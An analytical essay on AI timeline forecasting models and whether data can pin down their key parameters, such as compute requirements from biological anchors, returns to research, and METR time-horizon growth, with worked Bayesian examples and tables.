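# Can evidence settle the key parameters of AI timeline models?

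## Timeline models and what it means to settle a parameter

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, research effort and automation into a date for some AI milestone, or more often a range of dates with probabilities. The milestone may be transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or something narrower, such as an AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. The inputs to the equations are the model's parameters, such as how much computation the milestone requires, how fast research methods improve, and how much AI already speeds up AI development. Several of these models are on public web pages where anyone can enter other values and see how the date changes.

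Changing a timeline model's parameters can move its forecast a long way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a model with a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, remembers going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought more correct, and getting a median of around 2030 from the same equations. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) put full automation around 2040 with Davidson's own settings. Kokotajlo entered a far smaller figure for the computation required ($3 \times 10^{29}$ operations instead of $10^{36}$), made two further changes, and got a takeoff in mid-2028.

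A critic later argued that the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, and asked Kokotajlo why he wouldn't admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters are chosen to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

Still, a dispute in this form looks easier to resolve than one about the nature of intelligence. Two people who accept the same equations can list the inputs they disagree on and look for data on each. This works much better for some parameters than for others.

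### Effective compute and the models that use it

Most of the recent timeline models are based on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles if developers can reproduce last year's best result with half the operations. Effective compute lets a forecaster combine bigger computers and better methods on one scale.

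Thomas Kwa gives typical rates in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year as of January 2026. Together, the initial rates make effective compute grow thirteenfold a year. If they held, a milestone that needs ten thousand times today's effective compute would be about three and a half years away, and one that needs a hundred million times as much would be about seven. So when progress is fast, a forecaster who misjudges the requirement by a factor of ten thousand will misjudge the date by a few years. At the slower rates that Cotra assumed in 2020, the same error would put the date off by much more.

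Cotra's model starts with a probability distribution over the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, based on comparisons with biology, mainly the human brain. That requirement falls each year as algorithms improve, while the largest amount of compute that somebody would pay for rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year in which the two meet. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra named factors the model leaves out that could move the date either way. It could come sooner if a collection of specialized models transforms the economy before anyone can train a single model that would do so alone, or later if data and training environments run short even after the compute becomes affordable.

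Davidson kept the compute requirement and added feedback. Algorithms improve at a steady pace in Cotra's model whatever else happens, but in Davidson's the pace depends on research spending and on how many research tasks AI has already taken over. He splits the work into many tasks and specifies a gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of them and AI that can do all of them. While AI is between those two levels, it already helps to close the gap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, coded the model and ran the simulations, as described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. With more recent data, the same equations give earlier dates, and *Takeoff speeds update* reports a model result of full economic automation by 2030.

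Epoch AI then built its own model, GATE (2025), with an interactive sandbox for trying other inputs. GATE sets the compute requirement the same way its predecessors do and adds a model of the broader economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. With its median parameters, GATE gives a date of 2034, according to the review of earlier work in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

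The medians I have quoted so far hide a wide spread, and the spread comes from Monte Carlo simulation.

For each parameter, the forecaster chooses a range of values and says which are more likely. A computer draws one value for every parameter, runs the equations forward until the milestone arrives, and records the year. It repeats this with new draws many times to produce a distribution of years. In METR's model, for example, the share of AI research that AI could automate in January 2026 varies between a quarter and a half across runs, and the median run reaches 99 percent automation in mid-2032.

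The width of such a distribution comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs, which the equations carry through to the result. Running a million simulations instead of a thousand makes the curve smoother but adds no knowledge about the world. Epoch ran Davidson's model a second time, changing only the compute requirement, which it gave a more aggressive distribution. The two curves differ because they reflect different opinions about that one input.

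### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the successor to the model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The new model has 33 parameters by METR's count, compared with 8 in Kwa's simplified version. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch had all used the human brain to estimate the compute requirement. The AI Futures Project argues that by 2025 benchmark results were better evidence, and its model starts from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

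The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the forecaster picks a horizon requirement, the time horizon at which the milestone counts as reached. The model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to that requirement and finds the effective compute at that point. An S-shaped curve then gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute. As the share rises, the project has more coding labor and runs more experiments, although the chips available for experiments limit the increase.

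Stage 2 concerns research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when an AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. Its length depends on how much automated coding has sped up progress, how good the AI's taste was when coding was automated, and how quickly taste improves with further progress.

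In stage 3 the AI improves itself without human help. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, while good ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In some simulations AI goes from matching the best researchers to far exceeding humans at nearly everything within months. In others the acceleration fades and further progress requires more compute.

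The same formulas apply throughout. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute to give effective compute. More effective compute makes the AI better at coding and at judging experiments, which in turn raises research effort. An error in any one of these steps therefore affects the others. Kwa found that the date of the Automated Coder is especially sensitive to one factor, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Varying that factor across plausible values moved the date from 2028 to 2049.

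In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers' work. The other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results. All three gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

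The AI Futures Project writes that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". This is normal for the field. Kwa describes his own values as "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so his model's rough agreement with the AI Futures Project's larger one is much more a check on the equations than on the numbers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* requires a figure for how quickly trained human judges can tell model-written text from human text. No reliable data existed, so Epoch polled its own staff and used a distribution whose 85th percentile is about thirty times its 15th. A study of trained judges could replace this poll.

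Even with good values for every parameter, the equations could be wrong. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages, which the model omits. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo argued within a shared compute-based framework. Ege Erdil said there that such models deserve a lot of weight but probably miss important considerations, and that the evidence for them was too thin to support such extraordinary predictions. Measuring a parameter does not answer Erdil's objection, because the measurement only helps people who have already accepted the model.

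### What a measurement does to a prior

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, accept the model but disagree about one number, the returns to research, r. This is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The value 1 matters because once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the AI labor that the same chips can supply. If r is above 1, that extra labor is more than enough for the next doubling, and progress can speed up from better software alone. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody adds compute or people.

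Before seeing any data, Ann has a best guess of 0.7 for r, and Ben has a best guess of 1.6. Each guess is the center of a prior, the probability distribution a forecaster holds for a parameter before seeing a given piece of evidence. Both forecasters are quite uncertain, and each prior has a standard deviation of 0.5. A study then measures r at 1.1, with a standard error of 0.5.

If all the distributions are bell curves, the rule for combining them is a weighted average, in which each number counts in proportion to one over its squared error:

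$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{\text{prior}/\sigma_p^2 + \text{measurement}/\sigma_m^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the uncertainty of the prior and $\sigma_m$ is the error of the measurement. Both are 0.5, so each forecaster moves halfway to 1.1. Ann ends at 0.9 and Ben at 1.35. Both responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are still on opposite sides of 1. If the measurement's standard error were 0.1, it would count 25 times as much as the prior, and they would nearly agree.

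| | Before the study | After 1.1 ± 0.5 | After 1.1 ± 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's estimate of r | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Ann's probability that r is above 1 | 27% | 39% | 81% |
| Ben's estimate of r | 1.6 | 1.35 | 1.12 |
| Ben's probability that r is above 1 | 88% | 84% | 89% |

Even after the precise study, each of them still sees a 10% to 20% chance that r is below 1, so they agree but aren't certain. For a parameter to count as settled in practice, people who began with reasonable but different priors should end up close enough that the remaining difference no longer matters to the forecast.

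That standard is easier to meet for some parameters than for others, since some hardly affect the date. In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labor and compute in research has only a modest effect, because both inputs are growing quickly. The parameters that delayed automation most were the rate at which software improvements get harder to find and the amount of extra capability needed to automate further tasks. Forecasters using his model therefore need more precise estimates of these two parameters than of the balance between labor and compute.

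In principle, Ann and Ben could get the precise answer by repeating the cheap study, since averaging 25 studies with an error of 0.5 each reduces the error to 0.1 if their errors are independent. But if every study relies on the same flawed benchmark, or on the same estimate of how many researchers the companies employ, averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. If that shared error alone had a standard deviation of 0.5, a thousand studies would still leave Ann near 0.9 and Ben near 1.35.

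Real forecasters can keep disagreeing in this way for years. In a comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though the two forecasters share a model and see much the same evidence, and Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland disputed how the reader measured the gap but agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning".

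In the example above, every measurement narrows the forecaster's uncertainty about r. But learning something true about a parameter can still widen the range of dates a forecaster predicts. When asked whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If the data point to a later arrival, the same percentage uncertainty about the rate of progress produces a wider range of dates. Someone who is unsure of the rate by 20 percent is unsure of a date five years away by roughly one year, and of a date fifteen years away by roughly three.

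### When the data fix only a combination

More precision helps Ann and Ben because the study measures the number they disagree about. Often a study measures something else, such as the sum or ratio of two parameters, and then more precision can be useless. Economists call a parameter "identified" if enough data of the kind available would determine its value.

The returns to research show how this fails. Many timeline models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency A:

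$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the research input at a given moment, and k is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. The exponent λ sets how much progress increases with more simultaneous effort. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. When research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate, where r = λ/β.

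Suppose that research input and efficiency have both doubled every year for a long time. The ratio must then be 1, but λ = 0.4 with β = 0.4 fits this history perfectly, and so does λ = 0.8 with β = 0.8. Another twenty years of equally smooth growth would fit both pairs just as well. If Ann believes in the low value of λ, Ben believes in the high one, and neither has a firm view of β, each will use the data to infer the β that goes with their own λ, and they will disagree about λ as much as before.

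Their disagreement matters if AI suddenly multiplies research input by ten, because the effect depends on $\lambda$ itself and not only on the ratio. The growth rate of efficiency jumps by a factor of $10^{\lambda}$, which is about 2.5 for Ann and 6.3 for Ben. If efficiency had been doubling every twelve months, it now doubles in about five months on Ann's numbers and in under two on Ben's, at least until ideas get harder to find and the pace falls back. Data from before the jump could not show which forecast is right, however carefully it was recorded.

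A sudden change in research inputs would help tell the two parameters apart. If a company tripled its research staff in a month, or lost half its chips, the immediate change in its rate of progress would be direct evidence about λ. The two parameters are very hard to separate when growth is smoothly exponential, even though such growth is easy to extrapolate.

### Four obstacles

The example of λ and β illustrates one of four obstacles that keep evidence from settling the parameters of timeline models. They call for different remedies, and a parameter can face more than one obstacle.

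The most straightforward obstacle is that the data exist but are private. AI companies know how they divide their chips between training and experiments, and how a research team's output changed when it got more chips. Outsiders mostly have to guess. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 revision bases its estimate of current coding uplift partly on an internal survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo suspects that the employees overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but nobody outside Anthropic can check their answers against the company's records. This obstacle would disappear if the companies published more, since it isn't inherent in the parameter itself.

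Publishing more data of the same kind does not help where the data identify only a combination of parameters. The AI Futures Model has this problem in its account of coding as well as in its equation for research. Its coding module has three degrees of freedom: today's uplift, the distribution of difficulty across coding tasks, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. Present observations give the size of the uplift and its growth rate, which are only two constraints on three unknowns, so modelers have to assume something about the distribution of tasks. Today's uplift would look much the same whether a long tail of hard tasks remains beyond AI well after it has mastered the rest, or AI masters nearly all tasks at about the same level.

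A third obstacle is that the available data don't cover the conditions being forecast. Kwa would have liked to test his model on the years before 2026, but thought this was probably infeasible because the model mainly describes the effect of automating AI research, and there was little such automation before 2025. He also expects the ratio of effective labor to compute to change by a factor of ten to a hundred over the forecast period. Even excellent measurements at today's ratio may be of little help in predicting what happens at a ratio where no laboratory has worked.

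Data from outside the range can still rule out some values. In its Direct Approach model, Epoch AI adjusted its estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires because developers had already trained models with about $10^{25}$ operations without producing transformative AI. This removes the lowest values but does not show whether the requirement is a thousand or a billion times larger, which is where forecasters disagree. Later data will fill this kind of gap, but for some parameters the decisive data will arrive only with the event they were supposed to predict.

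Finally, a parameter's value may depend partly on how the parameter is defined. Effective compute has no meaning without a measure of capability, as the AI Futures Project points out. Efficiency is the saving in compute at an equal level of capability, and whether two models are equally capable depends on the test. A new training method might halve the compute needed for a given score in mathematics without reducing the compute needed for long programming projects. The AI Futures Project now displays progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and notes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". Two forecasters who use different tests can therefore report different rates of algorithmic progress without either making a mistake.

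Milestones have the same problem. The AI Futures Project doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to its Automated Coder milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that it cites, the median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. People have to close this gap by specifying which event they mean, because no experiment can do it.

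Even a small group working on one model can overlook this. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns from outside the technology, such as government intervention, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming none. The group cleared this up in August 2026, and its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

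## The compute needed for transformative AI with present algorithms

A forecaster who works with effective compute needs to estimate how much of it transformative AI requires. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 machine learning methods. She meant a single AI model whose many running copies would together count as transformative AI.

No one can directly test how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train, and most of the values Cotra considered are at least a billion times larger. By the time a company can afford a run that large, it will use newer algorithms. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy made the question a little more realistic by giving 2020 researchers two to five years to experiment with the extra compute and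 design the run. That run will still never take place, so anyone using evidence from real runs first has to convert their compute into the equivalent amount with 2020 algorithms.

### The six anchors

Cotra took the human brain as her reference point because it proves that general intelligence is possible. But there are several ways to count the computation that went into "training" a brain. She worked out six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists these medians and weights in its summary of her report:

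| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes as fast as a brain, with 1 to $10^3$ seconds of experience per unit of feedback | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | The same speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
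| Neural network, medium horizon | $10^3$ to $10^6$ seconds per unit of feedback | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^6$ to $10^9$ seconds per unit of feedback | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all six are far too low.

Each estimate began with a biological figure, which she then adjusted. The brain's computation over 32 years comes to about $10^{27}$ operations. She raised the median to $10^{28}$, partly because the devices people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lower figure would also have implied that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she had to assume how many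 of our ancestors were alive at a typical moment (about $10^{21}$) and how much each one computed (as much as a nematode, a tiny worm).

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, but together they have only 15 percent of the weight. The three neural network anchors have 65 percent, and the middle of the combined distribution falls within the medium-horizon anchor. Each of these three anchors covers a thousandfold range of horizons, and so at least a thousandfold range of compute.

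The long-horizon median is five orders of magnitude higher than the short-horizon median. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Effective compute would take nine years to grow by five orders of magnitude at the expected rate and just under five years at the actual rate.

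### Effective horizon length

The three neural network anchors differ only in their effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The horizon for judging whether a sentence is true is about the length of the sentence, but when the task is running a company, it may take months to tell whether a change helped.

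The training compute is then a product of three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times n$$

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and n is the number of units of feedback that a model of its size needs. A commenter on a later Epoch study gave rough values of $10^{16}$ for F, $10^{5}$ for H and $10^{14}$ for n, which multiply to $10^{35}$, the figure he remembered as Cotra's median. F comes from estimates of the brain's processing power, and n comes from experiments on how data needs grow with model size. Cotra had no comparable evidence for H. Her anchors allowed it to range from one second to one billion seconds, and she named it as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

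METR's time horizon has a similar name but is a test result for a finished model, while effective horizon length describes the feedback during training and helps determine how much compute training takes. The two can differ greatly for the same model. A language model gets much of its training by predicting the next fragment of text, with feedback after every fragment, and can afterwards complete programming tasks that take people hours.

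Alexander confuses the two when he argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Under that anchor, quick feedback is enough to train transformative AI in a run of around $10^{32}$ operations with 2020 methods. Ruling it out would require a run of that size that failed to produce transformative AI.

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that better estimates of H could not narrow the compute requirement. One way to estimate H is to run scaling experiments on the task, but these are difficult enough that even OpenAI has made mistakes in them. The other is to reason about how long the task's feedback loops are, which probably overestimates H. For example, someone learning to run a company gets a great deal of useful feedback long before the annual results come in.

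AI developers also have ways to avoid slow feedback. They can start with easy versions of a task, or train a model on something else first and carry the skills over, so that only a small part of the training uses the full horizon. Nobody knows how to predict which pieces a long task splits into or how much each one matters. The researcher thought refining Cotra's broad distribution wasn't worth the effort, but that it might be right to lean toward shorter horizons.

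### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch published the Direct Approach, a method that does not use the brain as a reference. It starts from a scaling law, a measured relationship between a language model's size, its training data and its errors in predicting text. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads a text and has to work out whether a human scientist or an AI wrote it. The better the AI, the more text the judge needs to be 90 percent sure.

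Epoch assumes that an AI is as competent as a scientist if nobody can tell its work from the scientist's. The AI meets this standard if a judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell the two apart. Epoch expects AI that can automate science to be transformative, so the compute for such a model should be enough for transformative AI. This amount is an upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, or transform the world in some other way.

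The scaling law comes from a DeepMind study of more than 400 language models and has this form:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\gamma}}$$

L is the average prediction error per token (a short piece of text), N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is the error that even a perfect model would make. The excess of L over $L_0$ is how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge, on average, for telling the AI from a human. If developers halve the excess, the judge needs twice as much text to tell them apart.

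Two further inputs turn this into a compute requirement. The human slowdown factor φ is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to identify the AI. In Convergence Analysis' chess example, an ideal judge needs 25 moves, and a human who can keep only a tenth of the evidence in mind needs 250, so φ is 10. The threshold of indistinguishability ψ is the amount of text over which the AI has to fool the human. The AI can therefore pass only if an ideal judge would need at least ψ/φ tokens to identify it.

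The compute requirement is very sensitive to these inputs. To make an ideal judge read ten times as much, developers have to cut the excess error tenfold, which means multiplying N by $10^{1/\alpha}$ and T by $10^{1/\gamma}$. Training compute is proportional to N times T, so with DeepMind's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the requirement goes up by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch's default 10th-to-90th-percentile range for φ is 6.6 to 433. This alone makes the requirement uncertain by about twelve orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors.

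Convergence Analysis tried other values in Epoch's interactive model, which by default gave a median date of 2033. Requiring the AI to fool the judge across ten times as much text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076. The group considered neither change wildly implausible.

Epoch described an experiment that could measure φ, but no experiment could measure ψ, because whether an AI should perform well over one paper or ten is a decision about what counts as doing science. Since only the ratio of the two matters, if two forecasters agreed on φ but differed tenfold on ψ, their estimates of the compute needed would still differ by about six orders of magnitude.

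Even the scaling law, the best-measured part of the method, has needed correction. In 2024 Epoch tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law, found that the published formula did not fit the data, and fitted new values. When Convergence Analysis used the new values in a separate version of Epoch's code, the median compute requirement fell from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

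### When a large training run falls short

Companies keep training larger models, and so far none has been transformative. Each such run is evidence that transformative AI requires more compute than the run used. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the compute required with 2020 algorithms is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of $10^{36}$ operations (also Davidson's median) and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. She then learns that a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations is not transformative.

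First she has to convert the run into 2020 operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, each operation now does the work of $3^6 = 729$ in 2020, and the run is worth about $4 \times 10^{29}$. If they improved tenfold a year, it is worth $5 \times 10^{32}$. She then removes the part of her prior that lies below the run and scales up the rest. If p is the probability that she had given to that part, the new median is

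$$\log_{10} C_{\text{median}} = 36 + 4\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table gives the results as powers of ten.

| Algorithmic progress | The run in 2020 operations | Share of prior removed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | – | – | 30.9 | 36.0 | 41.1 |
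| 3x a year | 29.6 | 5% | 31.8 | 36.3 | 41.3 |
| 10x a year | 32.7 | 20% | 33.7 | 37.0 | 41.6 |

The median rises by 0.3 orders of magnitude in one case and by one in the other, which is a small change for a prior this wide. Most of the change is at the low end of the distribution. With threefold progress, the run is well above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and with tenfold progress it is also above the median of her short-horizon anchor. The high end barely moves, because someone who thought the requirement might be $10^{41}$ expected this run to fail.

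Faster algorithmic progress makes the failure stronger evidence, so the forecaster raises her estimate of the requirement further. But it also narrows the remaining gap between the run and the requirement. The new median is 6.7 orders of magnitude above the run at threefold progress, but only 4.3 at tenfold.

The calculation also assumes that the run would have succeeded with enough compute. Cotra asks about a run designed to produce a transformative model, but a company that wants a better product soon may design a different kind of run. If the forecaster thinks such a run had an even chance of failing even with enough compute, the median at tenfold progress rises by only half an order of magnitude.

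### Working back from partial automation

Training runs that fail to produce transformative AI can only raise the estimate. Lowering it requires evidence that AI is getting close, and AI that can do part of the work seems to be such evidence. John Crox relied on this in his 2025 update of Davidson's model, which cut the requirement from $10^{36}$ to about $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations.

Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks, with 2.5 percent as his central estimate. He put these systems at about $10^{27}$ effective operations. He used Davidson's assumptions to estimate that going from AI that can do 2.5 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them would take a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute.

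Davidson's central assumption was that AI that can perform all cognitive tasks requires four orders of magnitude more compute than AI that can readily perform 20 percent of them, with anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. He assumed another two orders of magnitude between 1 percent and 20 percent. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he explains that he interpolated the compute requirements between 20 and 100 percent.

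His evidence for four orders of magnitude was varied and, as he acknowledged, weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated, "heroically" in the words of his Open Philanthropy report, from the relation between brain size and intelligence in humans. He calculated that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 IQ points, enough to cross the gap. Since a model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training compute, this implied a gap of two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks to be automated need training with much slower feedback than the first, the gap would be more than five. If companies find it hard to automate only part of a job, AI may be nearly capable of all the work by the time it does a fifth of it, which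 would make the gap smaller.

The estimate therefore takes its starting point from the observation about 2024 systems and the distance from there to full automation from Davidson's assumption. The result is sensitive to that distance. In his cautious scenario, Crox assumed that AI could do 1 percent of research tasks and that full automation was eight orders of magnitude away instead of six. This raised the requirement from $10^{33}$ to $10^{35}$, only a factor of ten below Davidson's original $10^{36}$.

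A better measurement of the share would help much less. In Davidson's scheme, the shares between 1 and 20 percent lie within two orders of magnitude of effective compute, so even a large error in Crox's 2.5 percent changes the requirement by less than a hundredfold. Davidson's plausible range for the increase in compute needed to go from 20 to 100 percent covers seven orders of magnitude. With Crox's central figures, AI should be able to automate 20 percent of tasks at around $2 \times 10^{28}$ effective operations. Forecasters could check that prediction if they agreed on how to count tasks, but they can learn how much more compute full automation takes only by observing AI's progress beyond 20 percent.

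Davidson's estimate of the gap also depended on the requirement. He kept the gap below nine orders of magnitude partly on the grounds that AGI would take $10^{36}$ operations, while $10^{27}$ would not be enough for 20 percent of tasks. Crox instead inferred the requirement from the gap.

### Objections to the anchors

The amount of computation in a brain is evidence about the compute AI needs only if the methods of 2020 turn computation into ability about as efficiently as biology does, or less efficiently by a known factor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, considered the whole anchor-based method flawed. He expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, and doubted that one could count such a change as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

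David Schneider-Joseph made a narrower objection that is harder to answer, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these are unrelated to the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But even at Cotra's own slow rate, with efficiency doubling every two to three years, algorithms improve by a factor of a hundred to a thousand in twenty years, so the same estimate can't be right for all three dates.

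The evolution anchor also leaves out the environment in which animals lived and competed, since it counts only the computation in their nervous systems. An AI project that wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate some of that environment, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

Alexander defends the model in Astral Codex Ten by arguing that the strange anchors hardly matter. The highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days) barely changes the model's estimates. This argument works for the median but less well for the tails, where the lifetime and evolution anchors have most of their influence. A forecast can fail in the tails too. By Alexander's account, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. Averaging the anchors is also less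 reassuring than averaging several noisy measurements of one quantity, because the anchors are rival theories of what AI needs. If all six are wrong, their average may be far from the truth.

He also argues that the date was late mainly because of Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, and that Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 with the right growth rates. But in Crox's own account, faster growth only brought the date forward from 2040 to late 2034, and he needed the lower compute requirement to reach 2030. Correcting the growth rates fixes a real error but does not show that the anchors were right.

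In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors but still found them useful for setting limits, which is the best case for them. If evolution's blind search produced general intelligence with $10^{41}$ operations, then engineers who can search more cleverly should need less, provided that the count left out nothing important. In 2020, when many people doubted that more compute would ever be enough, such a ceiling was informative. It is less useful for deciding between 2030 and 2040, because both dates are compatible with a requirement far below it.

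### From anchors to benchmarks

Kokotajlo had dealt with the problem in Davidson's model by entering his own, much lower figure for the compute requirement. When he and his colleagues built the AI Futures Model, they replaced that input with the trend in METR's time horizons, which they considered better evidence than the brain. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that critics accuse it of relying too much on straight lines on graphs, but maintains that a straight line is a great place to start.

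The advantage of this change is that every new AI system adds a point to the trend, so a forecaster who expected the wrong slope finds out within a year or two. Cotra's anchors could not be checked this way, because a new AI model in 2023 provided no evidence about animals such as nematodes. The AI Futures Project also applied the trend to a nearer milestone, an AI that can replace a company's programmers but may not be able to transform the world. Later stages of its forecasting model cover the remaining progress.

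The compute requirement is now a result of the calculation instead of an input. Forecasters once used their judgment to weight the anchors, and now use it to choose the horizon requirement and the shape of the trend leading to it. Suppose two forecasters choose horizon requirements that put the Automated Coder two years apart. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, as it does at the start of Kwa's model, they implicitly disagree by a factor of about 170 about the compute the Automated Coder needs.

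## Whether AI task length grows exponentially or faster

To turn a horizon requirement into a date, a forecaster must also assume how the time horizon will grow from today's level. If it keeps doubling at a steady pace, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential, and AI reaches very long tasks years earlier. Most of the evidence on how the horizon grows comes from METR.

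### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives programming and research tasks to skilled people and times them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length, and where nobody succeeds, METR estimates it. METR then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success at each length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent success rate, and that it is always much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which implies that b is about 0.8. On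 that curve, GPT-5 would have roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and would fail about a tenth of ten-minute tasks.

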